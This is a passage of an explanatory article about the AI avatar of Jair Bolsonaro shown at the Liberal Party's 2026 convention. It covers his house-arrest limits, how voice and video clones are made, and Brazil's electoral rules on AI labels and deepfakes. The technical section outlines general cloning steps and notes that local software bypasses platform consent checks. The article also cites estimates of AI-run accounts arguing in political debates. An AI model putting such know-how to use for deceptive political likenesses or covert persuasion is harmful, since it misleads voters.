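# The AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil's 2026 presidential campaign

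## Why could Jair Bolsonaro not campaign in 2026?

In July 2026, Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro was serving a prison sentence at home, on terms that forbade him to communicate with the public. On 25 July, his Liberal Party (PL) showed an AI avatar of him, a computer-generated video, at its national convention in São Paulo. The video supported his son Flávio, who ran for president and lost in October. Although it was labelled as AI-produced, left and centre-left parties challenged it in court, and the judges had to consider whether a party may campaign with the likeness of someone barred from campaigning.

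An AI avatar is a synthetic moving image and voice of a person, real or invented, that speaks words the person did not record. A deepfake, in the everyday sense, is realistic synthetic audio or video of a person, so a lifelike avatar of a real politician is also a deepfake, even if no one means to deceive. A label is a notice telling the audience that AI made or altered what they see or hear.

### The two courts

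The Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's highest court, interprets the constitution and also tries some criminal cases, including the one against Bolsonaro. LatinNews' *BRAZIL* (2026) notes that Justice Alexandre de Moraes presided over that case. He now supervises the sentence, deciding whether Bolsonaro stays at home or returns to prison, who may visit him and whether he may use a telephone.

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections. Its seven justices write the campaign rules and judge disputes under them. They can fine a campaign or order it to take material down, and in serious cases they can cancel a candidacy. Three of the seven also sit on the STF, including Kassio Nunes Marques, the TSE's president in 2026, whom Bolsonaro appointed to the STF (Brito and Magalhaes, 2026, *Brazil's Bolsonaro is barred from this year's election*). The two courts still have separate powers,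 so the TSE does not set the terms of a prisoner's custody, and the justice who supervises a sentence does not rule on whether a campaign advertisement is lawful.

### The bar from office

Bolsonaro was president of Brazil from 2019 to 2022. He lost the 2022 runoff to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party (PT) by less than two percentage points.

The TSE barred Bolsonaro from office over a meeting he held before the 2022 election. In July 2022 he invited foreign ambassadors to the presidential residence and told them, without evidence, that Brazil's electronic voting system was open to fraud. According to the TSE's report on the case, the complaint accused him of using state resources to help his candidacy: the meeting took place in an official palace, a public television channel broadcast it, and social media then spread the false claims further. On 30 June 2023 the court found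 him responsible for abuse of political power and misuse of the media, by five votes to two. The ban runs for eight years from the 2022 election, so he could not stand in 2026.

That decision barred Bolsonaro from running but would still have allowed him to campaign for his son. Ineligible politicians in Brazil can endorse candidates, as Bolsonaro did at rallies around the country before the 2024 municipal elections. He could not campaign in 2026 because of the criminal case.

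### The coup conviction

Prosecutors charged Bolsonaro with leading a plot to stay in power after his defeat. A panel of five STF justices convicted him by four votes to one on 11 September 2025. The vote to acquit came the day before, according to a photograph caption in Agência Brasil's *Moraes mantém Jair Bolsonaro em prisão domiciliar* (2026). The offences included leading an armed criminal organisation and attempting the violent abolition of the democratic rule of law, according to Associated Press' *Brazil's Bolsonaro to serve sentence at home due to ill health* (2026). Bolsonaro denies any wrongdoing.

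Bolsonaro's sentence is 27 years and 3 months, which many news reports round to 27 years. According to *Execução Penal 169 Distrito Federal* (Moraes, 2026), a decision in the sentence proceedings, it consists of 24 years and 9 months of *reclusão*, the more severe form of imprisonment in Brazilian law, and 2 years and 6 months of *detenção*, the lighter form, plus a fine. He must begin the term in the "closed regime", which means full-time confinement.

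Bolsonaro did not begin serving his sentence immediately because his appeals were still open. On 22 November 2025, police arrested him after he used a soldering iron on his electronic ankle monitor and Moraes judged him a flight risk. On 25 November, Moraes ordered the sentence to begin. Bolsonaro spent the first weeks in a room at the Federal Police building in Brasília. In January 2026, Moraes moved him to a military police battalion inside the city's Papuda prison complex. The conviction also added to his existing ban from office, because Brazil's constitution suspends the political rights of anyone with a final criminal conviction.

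Bolsonaro's house arrest in 2026 followed an earlier one, before the verdict. Moraes ordered the earlier one on 4 August 2025 because Bolsonaro had violated precautionary measures in force during the trial (Hairsine, 2025, *Brazil's top court orders house arrest for Bolsonaro*). The day before, Bolsonaro had addressed supporters in Rio de Janeiro through the phone of one of his sons. Flávio posted the message on Instagram and then removed it, which Moraes took as a sign that the family knew the message was illegal, according to Michigan Public (2025). A year before the avatar appeared, Moraes had therefore already held Bolsonaro accountable for a message that reached the public through his sons.

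### Serving the sentence at home

Bolsonaro went into hospital with pneumonia on 13 March 2026. His lawyers had long asked for him to serve his sentence at home, and this time the prosecution agreed. In an opinion of 23 March, Prosecutor-General Gonet Branco (2026) wrote that Bolsonaro's health could worsen suddenly and unpredictably and needed monitoring around the clock. Moraes granted the request the next day, for an initial 90 days, and Bolsonaro went home to Brasília on 27 March.

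The arrangement is called humanitarian house arrest: the prisoner serves the sentence at home for health reasons, under conditions that the supervising judge sets. Only the place changes. The sentence and its closed regime stay as they were. Matos (2026), in *Decisão de Moraes cerca mais Bolsonaro. Entenda as razões*, sets out the conditions:

- Bolsonaro may not leave the house. He wears an ankle monitor that sends officers an automatic alert if anything changes, and they may check on him in person at any time.
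- He may not use a mobile phone or social media, or have any other form of contact with the outside world, either directly or through third parties. In practice this rules out interviews, recorded videos and talks with political allies.
- Lawyers, doctors and relatives with prior authorisation may visit. Officers register and search them and hold their electronic devices at the entrance. Anyone else, political allies included, needs specific permission from the court.
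- Nobody may hold a demonstration within one kilometre of the house.
- Any breach can end the house arrest immediately and send him back to prison.

The conditions kept telephones out of the house, but an authorised relative could still leave with a sheet of paper. Letícia Moreira, a criminal lawyer whom Matos interviewed, was therefore too confident in thinking that the ban on communication and the control of visits left practically no room for evasion.

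Moraes extended the house arrest on 3 July 2026, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Moraes decide manter prisão domiciliar humanitária de Bolsonaro* (2026). He left the restrictions in place, and the house arrest has continued past the election. Bolsonaro returned to it on 5 December after two weeks in hospital with an intestinal obstruction and pneumonia, according to RTP's *Jair Bolsonaro. Ex-presidente brasileiro teve alta e regressou à prisão domiciliária* (2026).

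### Flávio's candidacy and the election calendar

Flávio Bolsonaro, Jair's eldest son and a senator for Rio de Janeiro, ran for president as the PL's candidate and his father's chosen successor. His main opponent was President Lula, who was seeking a fourth term. By mid-July, ten other people had declared an interest in running, including Ronaldo Caiado and Romeu Zema, right-wing politicians who have governed states and could compete for Flávio's voters.

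A BTG Pactual/Nexus poll from 13 July, reported in the newspaper column *Moraes proíbe Bolsonaro de ver o filho* (Azedo, 2026), gives an idea of how much Flávio depended on his father's following. Lula had 40% of first-round voting intentions and Flávio 34%. When the pollsters didn't offer a list of names, Flávio's share fell to 24% and Lula's to 35%. Of the people who had voted for Jair Bolsonaro in the 2022 runoff, 72% backed Flávio, which left more than a quarter still to win over. Half of all respondents said they would never vote for Flávio, which limited what he could gain elsewhere.

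The family was divided. Michelle Bolsonaro, Jair's wife, who was popular among evangelical voters, had accused her stepson Flávio of misogyny and resigned as head of the party's women's wing. Flávio's support had slipped from 38% to 33% between March and June. Jair could have settled who spoke for the movement with a public statement, but he was not allowed to make one. Brito and Magalhaes describe the campaign's dilemma as how to use his popularity among conservatives when he may not address them.

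Under Brazilian law, parties had to hold their conventions, where they formally choose candidates, between 20 July and 5 August 2026, and register those candidates by 15 August. The official campaign opened on 16 August, about three weeks after the PL's convention on 25 July. Candidates who ask the public for votes before the official campaign opens risk a penalty for early campaigning. The first round fell on 4 October, with a runoff between the two leading candidates set for 25 October if nobody won more than half of the valid votes.

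### The letter and the July restrictions

On the weekend of 11 and 12 July, Flávio read out a handwritten letter from his father during a live broadcast on social media. In the letter, addressed "to Brazilians", Jair Bolsonaro named Flávio as his spokesman and wrote that it was time "to set aside any differences" and support his son's candidacy, according to *Brazil justice suspends visits to ex-President Bolsonaro for 30 days* (Magalhaes and Romani, 2026).

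On Monday 13 July, without waiting for a request from prosecutors, Moraes barred Flávio from visiting his father for 90 days. He reasoned that Flávio had used a family visit to obtain a political text and then published it, although the terms of Jair Bolsonaro's house arrest forbade him to use social media, even through other people. Moraes gave the former president's lawyers 48 hours to explain the letter. He left the question of early campaigning to the electoral authorities and sent his decision and the videos to the electoral prosecutors, who could decide whether to bring a case before the TSE.

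Flávio called the decision arbitrary and unconstitutional. His lawyers argued that a prisoner has a right to see his family and to communicate with the outside world. They added that Flávio is one of his father's lawyers, so the ban also cut off a client from his counsel. Jair Bolsonaro's own defence instead told the STF that he had not known the letter would be read in public or posted online.

The prosecutor-general did not believe this. According to Correio Braziliense (2026), he reasoned that a letter to all Brazilians that appoints a spokesman and endorses a candidate has no evident purpose other than to reach voters. He still advised against sending Bolsonaro back to prison, which opposition politicians had demanded, and proposed tighter limits on visits instead.

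Moraes largely followed that advice. On 17 July he found that Bolsonaro had disregarded a condition of his house arrest, but let him stay at home and added new restrictions. For 30 days only lawyers, doctors and physiotherapists could enter the house. Until the end of the elections Bolsonaro could receive no visits with a political or electoral purpose, which ruled out a planned visit by Argentina's president, Javier Milei. Moraes also forbade him to release political or electoral statements by any means, including through third parties, according to Agência Brasil's *Moraes suspende visitas a Bolsonaro na prisão domiciliar* (2026). This last restriction matters most for the avatar because it applies to a kind of message, whatever the medium. The March conditions had dealt mainly with how Bolsonaro might reach the outside world, by phone, online or through visitors.

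The ban on Flávio's visits ran to about 11 October, a week after the first round. On 21 August Moraes allowed two of Bolsonaro's other sons, Carlos and Jair Renan, to visit, but Flávio remained barred, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Moraes autoriza visitas de Carlos e Jair Renan a Bolsonaro* (2026).

It is less clear whether the restrictions hurt the campaign. Azedo reported that Flávio's strategists expected the visiting ban to help more than harm, because supporters would see a judge keeping a son from his father. He saw support for this in the BTG Pactual/Nexus poll, where Flávio had recovered from 33% to 34%. But that one-point gain is within the poll's two-point margin of error, and the poll came out the same day as the ban, too early to reflect any reaction to it.

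*O argumento de Bolsonaro em recurso contra decisão de Alexandre de Moraes* (Kusumoto, 2026) reported on 24 July that Bolsonaro had appealed against the new restrictions. The PL's convention opened in São Paulo the next day. Under the orders then in force, he could not attend, phone in, or send a letter or recorded message.

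## What did the avatar say, and how are such videos made?

The PL showed Jair Bolsonaro's avatar on a giant screen at its convention in the Mercado Pago Hall, in São Paulo's Pacaembu stadium. The video opened the event, according to The Brazilian Report's *An AI Bolsonaro tests Brazil's election courts* (2026). Bloomberg timed it at 46 seconds, according to The Next Web's *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway* (2026).

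### The message

Lago, Matos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciliação com Michelle e presença de Bolsonaro foram os trunfos do PL*, printed the avatar's speech almost in full. Its points came in this order:

1. The figure on the screen was not Bolsonaro but a simulation of his image and voice, made with AI.
2. He was "imprisoned and silenced" by an unjust and arbitrary decision, over something he had never done.
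3. No prison would silence the hope that he and his supporters had awakened, or the millions of Brazilians who believe in their country.
4. The audience should welcome "with open arms" the person he had chosen to replace him, his son Flávio, "blood of my blood".
5. Brazil has a future, and that future is Flávio Bolsonaro.

The printed text is about 100 Portuguese words, which take roughly 45 seconds to say at an ordinary pace, so little can be missing from it. Mac Cord (2026), in *Ex-presidente não autorizou vídeo, diz defesa*, gives a slightly longer last line, in which the future is "Flávio Bolsonaro president". Wright (2026), in *Jair Bolsonaro's AI Clone Is Already Causing Trouble in Brazil's Election*, wrote that the avatar implored the crowd to vote for Flávio. That is a fair reading of the speech's purpose, but neither version of the text contains the word "vote", and Flávio's lawyers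 later told the TSE that the video contained no request for votes.

The disclosure takes up less than a fifth of the speech. The avatar then speaks as Bolsonaro, in the first person, about his conviction and his choice of successor. Bolsonaro had already taken most of these positions himself. He denies the coup plot, and his July letter endorsed Flávio. But the wording was new, and his lawyers told the STF that he had not authorised the use of his image and voice.

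The video also had a visual label. According to Mac Cord, Flávio's lawyers described the avatar to the TSE as a "technological puppet" with explicit watermarks showing that it was AI. Once people share a video, a watermark can be more useful than a spoken notice, because a mark that stays on the screen throughout is harder to remove than the opening seconds.

### In the hall and online

Four absent members of the Bolsonaro family appeared at the convention on video, and only Jair's video was AI-generated. Michelle Bolsonaro sent a recording in which she made peace with Flávio and explained that she was at home looking after Jair. Flávio's brothers Eduardo, who was in the United States, and Carlos, who was running for the Senate in Santa Catarina, also spoke by video.

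Flávio responded as if his father had just spoken. Visibly moved, he called him "Pai" ("Dad"), promised to honour him and predicted that Jair would put the presidential sash on him in January. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, spoke at the convention in person.

The party had good reason to want its former leader there. Lago and colleagues noted that the PL had not yet recruited any other party into an alliance behind Flávio or chosen a vice-presidential candidate. Adriano Canutto, a political marketing specialist they interviewed, thought the campaign's main asset depended entirely on how much of Jair Bolsonaro's political capital passed to his son.

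The video quickly spread beyond the thousands of people in the hall. The PL and Flávio streamed the convention live on their YouTube channels, and opponents later cited the livestreams in a complaint to the STF. Wright quoted from a copy on YouTube, and Moraes, in his order demanding an explanation from the former president's lawyers, described the video as widely shared on social media. Brazilian and foreign news outlets then reported the speech and reprinted stills from it. Press coverage that week gave no viewing figures for the livestreams or the copies, so the size of the wider audience is unclear.

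### Substitutes for an absent leader

The idea of an AI Bolsonaro was at least eight months old by then. After he went to prison in November 2025, the news agency Folhapress reported that PL leaders were looking for ways to make up for his absence in the election year. Their ideas included cardboard figures of him at party events and AI content announcing his support for the party's candidates. The AI proposal had reached Valdemar Costa Neto, the party's president.

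Banners and cardboard cut-outs of Bolsonaro had already become more common at PL events since his first house arrest in August 2025. On 22 November, Flávio spoke and prayed at a vigil next to a life-size cardboard figure of his father. Mello Araújo, the deputy mayor of São Paulo, made and posted composite pictures that included Bolsonaro. In WhatsApp groups, PL supporters and politicians shared links to tools that add the former president to a user's photograph.

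These substitutes had to replace a lot of campaigning. In the first half of 2024 alone, Bolsonaro visited more than 20 cities in the three states with the most voters. PL members of Congress expected his absence to most hurt candidates who had no local base and depended on social media and ideological voters. Michelle Bolsonaro and Nikolas Ferreira, a federal deputy with a national following, could draw crowds in his place, but both were expected to be busy with their own campaigns.

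Some people in the party opposed using AI. They feared that candidates whom Bolsonaro did not support would use it to generate endorsements from him. They also expected opponents to attack AI material as misleading even if it was clearly labeled. Opponents did challenge the convention video the next day.

Folhapress also asked Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, who thought such content would in principle be lawful if it carried a label and did not lead voters to believe that Bolsonaro was free. The convention script fits this advice closely, with a mention of his imprisonment immediately after the disclosure. There is no evidence that the scriptwriters were following Maranhão, but the campaign's lawyers had discussed the risks and considered the video compatible with both the TSE's rules and the restrictions on Bolsonaro, according to aRede's *Campanha de Flávio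 descarta punição por IA de Bolsonaro em convenção* (2026). Brito and Magalhaes cite a report in the newspaper O Globo that the campaign regarded the disclosure as a sufficient legal basis.

The PL was preparing to use the virtual Bolsonaro again after the convention if the TSE found the video lawful, according to Correio da Manhã's *Cuidado! Um robô pode decidir o seu voto nas eleições deste ano* (2026). The column also describes what other parties might then do. Ronaldo Caiado's party could show Juscelino Kubitschek, a president from the 1950s, endorsing Caiado, and the PT could have Getúlio Vargas, who died in 1954, ask workers to back Lula. These examples are speculative but technically realistic, because making a likeness requires recordings or pictures of a person, not their cooperation.

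### Making a speaking likeness

Ribeiro (2026), in *A manobra de campanha de Flávio para Bolsonaro 'participar' de convenção*, attributed the video to Flávio's team. Press reports from the following days did not name a studio, a scriptwriter or a piece of software, and the team did not comment on the video to Reuters. The exact method is therefore not public, but most videos of this kind go through the same steps:

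1. The makers collect source material: recordings in which the person speaks clearly, and photographs or footage that show the face well.
2. Voice-cloning software analyses a sample of the speech. It turns the sample into a set of numbers that represent the voice's characteristics, such as its pitch, timbre and accent. Some systems also train further on hours of the person's recordings, which usually gives a closer match.
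3. Someone writes the script. A language model can draft it, but the person in the video need not have said any of it before.
4. A speech synthesis model reads the script in the cloned voice. The makers can generate the same sentence several times and keep the version that sounds most natural.
5. Another model produces the picture to match the audio. In lip synchronisation, the makers start with existing footage and the software redraws the mouth and the area around it. In image-to-video generation, they start with as little as one photograph and the software generates every frame, including the head movements, blinking and gestures.
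6. An editor joins the pieces, adds music, captions or a watermark, and exports the file.

The choice in the fifth step affects how much of the result is synthetic. With lip synchronisation, the body, clothes and room may come from a real recording, and only the words and the mouth are new. The campaign of Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan combined old footage with cloned audio, according to Global Voices' *How AI is used to influence global elections* (2026). Image-to-video generation shows an event that never took place.

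One clue to how the PL made its video comes from Flávio's team, which argued that it never mixed fabricated footage with real images, according to The Next Web. Taken literally, this suggests that the footage was entirely generated, rather than an old recording with altered mouth movements. But the claim is weak evidence, because it comes from the campaign's side in a legal dispute.

Earlier deepfakes generally needed an existing video to alter. In May 2019, the journalist Bruno Sartori made a satirical clip of then-President Bolsonaro dressed as Chapulín Colorado, the hero of a Mexican comedy series. Sartori combined a clip of the character with one of Bolsonaro speaking in Dallas, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian journalist uses deepfake to make political satire* (2019). By early 2026, generative AI could produce, without a base video, the kind of content once typical of deepfakes,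 as Coura, Liz and Gomes point out in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*.

The amount of material needed has fallen as well. The South Korean company DeepBrain AI used 20 hours of audio and video to build an avatar of Yoon Suk-yeol for the 2022 presidential election, according to *AI for President*. In 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which imitated a voice from a three-second recording. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its Voice Engine needed 15 seconds. Such a short sample can capture how a voice sounds, but it contains little of how the person pauses, stresses words or gets angry, so longer recordings still help to make a politician's avatar convincing. Long recordings of Bolsonaro are easy to find because he made regular live broadcasts on social media as president, often weekly.

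Such videos also take little time and money to make. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received an automated call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The magician who made the audio told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost one dollar. Video takes more computing than audio, and a campaign would spend more on getting the face right, but one person with a commercial subscription could make a clip of under a minute. The tools have also improved in the almost three years since the New Hampshire call.

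The companies that sell these tools try to prevent unauthorised copies. Souza (2026) interviewed José Jance Marques, a lawyer and doctoral researcher at the University of Brasília, in *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE*. Marques said that the two main platforms, HeyGen for video and ElevenLabs for voice, require a live check before they clone anyone. The person reads out phrases and codes so the platform can compare their face and voice. Marques concluded that nobody could have made the convention video without Bolsonaro's participation.

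The video's existence does not show whether Bolsonaro took part in it. Some commercial services require the person being cloned to read out a code, but voice-cloning and video models are also available as free software that anyone can run on their own computer without this check. Commercial checks can also fail. The security company Pindrop traced the fake Biden call to ElevenLabs' technology, although Biden had not read out a code for it. Even a person who did pass a check may have done so long before someone used the clone.

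Marques also said that the platforms normally keep records of everything users generate, and that HeyGen and ElevenLabs had recently signed an agreement to share information with the TSE. If the PL used either service, the company should be able to identify which account produced the video and when. A video made with software on a private computer leaves no such record with a company.

### Was the avatar live?

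Several days after the convention, Vivek (2026), in *AI turned a disgraced President under house arrest into a live avatar*, used a word that most other reports did not. "Live" can suggest that Bolsonaro's likeness was responding to events in the hall, or that someone was controlling it from elsewhere. Whether it was live depends on which of these technologies the party used:

- A pre-rendered clip is an ordinary video file. The makers finish it in advance and can redo any sentence they do not like. At the event, an operator presses play.
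- A performer can drive a likeness in real time. An actor speaks in front of a camera while software transfers the actor's expressions to the other person's face and converts the voice, with a short delay. The actor can react to applause, answer a question or depart from the script.
- A conversational avatar works without an actor. Speech recognition turns a question into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis and animation software deliver it a moment later. The operators can give the model instructions and forbid subjects, but they do not know its exact words in advance.

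Viewers can easily mistake a pre-rendered clip for a conversation. Yoon's avatar in South Korea answered voters' questions in videos that his campaign published. A fitting answer alone doesn't show viewers whether a language model wrote it on the spot or a staff member wrote it the day before.

Software that holds real conversations did play a part in Brazil's 2026 campaign, according to IRIA, a Brazilian institute that works on AI regulation. IRIA studied about 10,300 people and accounts commenting on political content online, Correio da Manhã reported. It estimated that 7.6% of the accounts around Flávio and 5.5% of those around Lula were probably artificial, and said these accounts could adapt their arguments during a debate. It did not identify who was responsible for them. The accounts wrote comments on social media and were not talking likenesses of a politician.

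The avatar shown at the convention was probably a pre-rendered clip. Wright described a video projected in front of the crowd, News Central TV's *Bolsonaro Denies Deepfake Campaign Video* called it a campaign video released during the event, and Lago and colleagues compared it to a film. The speech was short and followed a fixed script. None of these accounts describes the avatar reacting to the audience or replying when Flávio spoke to his father after the video. The lawyers' assessment is also consistent with a pre-rendered clip, because they could review a finished video word by word, but not an avatar that improvises.

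None of this strictly rules out an actor behind the scenes reading the same 100 words in real time. But that would have risked a technical failure in front of thousands of people, with no benefit if the avatar was not going to interact with anyone. The video was "live" only in the sense that the audience watched it at a live event. The PL could therefore check and change every word, including the disclosure at the beginning, before showing it.

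## What did Brazil's election rules say about AI likenesses?

When the PL showed its video on 25 July 2026, Brazil's election rules let campaigns use AI-generated images and voices if they labelled them. Another provision, which was hard to reconcile with this one, banned synthetic audio and video of a person made to help or harm a candidacy, with no exception for labelled content.

Both provisions are in *Resolução nº 23.610* (2019), the TSE's rules on electoral advertising. Congress passes Brazil's election laws, and the court issues detailed rules for applying them by 5 March of each election year. These rules cannot restrict rights or create penalties that the law does not provide for. Justice Nunes Marques acknowledged this limit in *Resolução nº 23.757* (2026), a separate TSE text on electoral offences.

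The TSE added the AI provisions in February 2024 through *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) and extended them through *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). The justices approved the 2026 resolution unanimously on 2 March, and it took effect on 4 March, the day the TSE published it in its official gazette.

Article 3-C extends the two main AI provisions, Articles 9-B and 9-C, to political content published outside the official campaign period, including before it opens, as far as they are applicable. Coura and colleagues, three members of the Brazilian Academy of Electoral and Political Law (ABRADEP), criticized this for giving campaigns no objective date on which their duties begin.

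### The duty to label

Article 9-B covers multimedia content in which a campaign uses AI or an equivalent technology to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. Whoever is responsible for the advertising must tell the audience that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and which technology they used. The notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible.

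The form of the notice depends on the medium. Audio must begin with it. A still image needs a watermark and a mention in the audio description for blind people. Video needs both the opening notice and the watermark, and printed material needs a notice on every page. The convention video followed this format closely, with a spoken disclosure and watermarks.

The article does not specify how long a watermark must stay on screen or whether "AI" is enough to name the technology. In February 2026, Coura and colleagues proposed a standard seal that stays visible throughout, a narrated notice in the first five seconds, and the name of the technology or software. The TSE did not change the format rules for video.

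Three kinds of editing need no label: adjustments to picture or sound quality, graphic elements such as logos, and customary campaign marketing techniques. The resolution's example of such a technique is a montage that makes candidates and supporters appear to be in the same photograph. The PL could therefore put Jair Bolsonaro next to his son on a leaflet without a label, even if the two had never posed together.

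Paragraph 3 of the article covers chatbots, avatars and synthetic content that a campaign uses as an intermediary to communicate with people. They need a label too, and they may not simulate a conversation (*interlocução*) with the candidate or any other real person. A chatbot that answers voters' questions in a candidate's voice clearly breaks this rule. It is less clear whether a pre-rendered speech does, because the avatar addresses the audience but cannot reply.

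### The ban on deepfakes

The opening part of Article 9-C bars campaigns from using fabricated or manipulated content to spread claims that are notoriously untrue or taken out of context, if this could damage the balance or integrity of the election. A court applying it has to consider whether the content is false and how much harm it could do.

Paragraph 1 contains the ban on deepfakes, and its conditions are different:

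- The content is synthetic audio, video or a combination of the two. Still images fall outside the paragraph.
- Someone has generated or manipulated it digitally to create, replace or alter a person's image or voice.
- The person may be living, dead or fictitious.
- The purpose is to harm or favour a candidacy.

The ban applies even with authorisation ("ainda que mediante autorização"). Whether Jair Bolsonaro had agreed to the use of his likeness therefore made no difference under this paragraph of the rules, although it mattered a great deal for his house arrest.

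Nothing in these conditions requires the video to be realistic or misleading. The only hint of such a requirement is the term "deep fake", in brackets at the end. The term could be a label for everything before it, in which case the ban covers even an obvious cartoon with a cloned voice, or it could limit the ban to convincing imitations, which is what people usually mean by a deepfake. On 1 September the TSE chose a narrower reading, requiring a high degree of realism and limiting the ban to electoral advertising, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026).

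### What the court added in March 2026

The most visible addition was a blackout around the vote. From 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled. For the first round on 4 October, the blackout ran from about 1 to 5 October. It covers Jair Bolsonaro as well as the candidates, because a former president is a public figure.

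Nunes Marques, who presented the changes to the court, said the aim was to prevent unwelcome surprises in the most critical period. Justice Dias Toffoli called the blackout a "technological silence" in the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). The court may have had an Argentine case in mind, according to *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a note from the free-expression organisation Article 19 and two Brazilian research groups. In that case, an AI video showed former president Mauricio Macri withdrawing his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and asking people to vote for her opponent. It came out hours before the 2025 legislative election in the city of Buenos Aires, which left her campaign little time to correct it.

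Normally, a person who complains about a video must prove that it is unlawful. Another new article, 9-I, lets a judge shift that burden to the campaign if digital manipulation would be excessively difficult to prove. The judge must give reasons, and the campaign must then show how and at which stages it used AI, and that the information in the video is true.

Boselli and colleagues warn that campaigns could abuse this power by challenging genuine recordings. Someone who filmed a speech on a phone may have no records proving they did not use AI, and someone who shared another person's clip may not know how it was made. Automatic detectors are too unreliable to determine on their own whether a recording is genuine. The risk is smaller with a video like the PL's, because the campaign disclosed the use of AI. A judge could still use the article to find out how a campaign made such a video.

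In 2024 the TSE made online platforms jointly liable during the election period if they failed to immediately remove AI content that lacked a proper label. Since March 2026 this rule has also covered AI content that breaks any of the resolution's bans. Companies that offer AI systems also may not create sexual images of candidates, even if a user asks for them.

The rule on livestreams dates from 2024, before the other changes. It allows parties and prospective candidates to stream pre-campaign events only on their own profiles and channels. Radio and television stations and company-owned websites and channels may not carry the streams. The 2026 revision only added party federations (formal alliances of parties) to those allowed to stream. Contributors to the public consultation had asked for an exception for news coverage, arguing that something newsworthy could happen during a stream. The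 TSE accepted neither this exception nor another proposal to ban only the continuous relay of a whole event.

### Penalties

The consequences range from losing a post to losing an office:

- **Removal:** A platform must take down unlabelled content, simulated conversations and anything that breaks the blackout, either on its own initiative or on a court's order.
- **Fines:** A court can impose the fine in Article 57-D of Law 9.504, Brazil's main election statute, which runs from R$5,000 to R$30,000. Removing the video does not prevent a fine. Early campaigning has a separate fine of R$5,000 to R$25,000, or the cost of the advertising if that is higher. The candidate who benefits also has to pay if they knew about the advertising beforehand.
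- **Loss of candidacy or office:** Article 9-C classes a breach of its bans as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, which leads to the cancellation of the candidate's registration or mandate.
- **Criminal liability:** The same article calls for an investigation under the Electoral Code, which makes it an offence to produce, offer or sell videos with untrue content about parties or candidates.

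Taken literally, the third penalty is automatic, so a president could lose office over ten seconds of cloned voice. The March 2026 resolution on electoral offences is more flexible: unlawful AI content always counts as misuse of the media, but counts as abuse of political and economic power only if the circumstances justify it. Coura and colleagues wanted cancellation to depend expressly on how serious the case was. A court would probably consider that anyway, because a resolution cannot create penalties beyond those in the law.

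### Where does the label stop being enough?

Article 9-B allows a campaign to "create", "replace" or "alter" images and sounds with AI if it adds a label. Article 9-C uses the same verbs to ban deepfakes of a person's image or voice. Coura and colleagues point out that the resolution offers no practical test for telling permitted content from a banned deepfake. They describe the result as a kind of self-service, in which each side in a dispute picks the article that suits it.

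On a strict reading, the two articles are compatible, because the ban covers all synthetic audio and video of people and the duty to label applies to the rest, such as still images, invented landscapes or music. But this reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 3 of Article 9-B, which allows campaigns to use avatars if they label them. A labelled, invented presenter who reads out a party's programme would comply with that paragraph but would be banned under the strict reading of Article 9-C, because the presenter is a "fictitious person" and the programme is meant to favour the party's candidates.

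A narrower reading solves this problem by limiting the ban to deceptive imitations. It also makes sense of the words about authorisation, since a politician's consent does not protect voters from being misled. Boselli and colleagues found both approaches in the electoral courts. Some judges applied the paragraph literally, while others applied the ban only to hyper-realistic content that seems authentic. The TSE could have settled the matter in March 2026, but it did not change the definition.

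The blackout gives the narrower reading some support. If Article 9-C already bans every synthetic video of a politician, the court had little reason to ban labelled ones again for four days. Boselli and colleagues raise this possible duplication and conclude that the court probably wanted to briefly stop even lawful, labelled content. That would mean such content is lawful for the rest of the year. The argument is not conclusive, because the blackout also covers still images and videos that neither help nor harm a candidate, so it would add something even on the strict reading.

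The blackout rule is a more useful comparison because the TSE wrote that it bans content "even if labelled". In Article 9-C, the court wrote only that authorisation makes no difference and did not mention labels. A campaign's lawyer can argue that if the court had meant to ban labelled content there too, it would have said so. The other side can answer that an exception for labelled content would also have to be written down, and that Article 9-C contains none.

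Coura and colleagues drafted an alternative rule that would ban any synthetic content that uses existing material to imitate an identifiable person, and allow labelled content that imitates nobody in particular. They would apply the ban even when the person consents, because consent can be coerced or strategic. Fictional presenters would become lawful, but an avatar of a real politician would remain unlawful however clearly the campaign labelled it. This rule would have been easier to apply than the existing text, but it would also have banned some harmless uses that they mention, such as a candidate's cloned voice in material for people with disabilities.

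### The fake celebrities in Fortaleza

The TSE had taken the strict view less than three months before the convention, in a case from the 2024 mayoral election in Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará. Evandro Leitão, the PT's candidate, had posted a TikTok video that used AI to alter the speech of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo so that each seemed to say a slogan meaning roughly "I'm with Leitão". His opponent in the case was André Fernandes, the PL candidate he beat in the election.

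The courts disagreed about whether such a video could do harm. A first judge fined Leitão R$15,000. The regional electoral court cancelled the fine because it did not believe the video could favour or harm a candidacy, or influence voters' state of mind. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the TSE, ruling alone, then restored the fine, and Leitão appealed to the full court.

Leitão's lawyers described the clip as an obvious joke with crude editing, and noted that the STF protects satire and exaggeration as well as truthful speech. They said the regional courts had settled on a definition of deepfake that requires a realistic appearance. They also argued that paragraph 1 of Article 9-C depends on the opening of the article, so a deepfake is unlawful only if it spreads false facts that could damage the election. This last argument has some basis in Brazilian drafting practice, where paragraphs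 normally complement the opening of an article or make exceptions to it.

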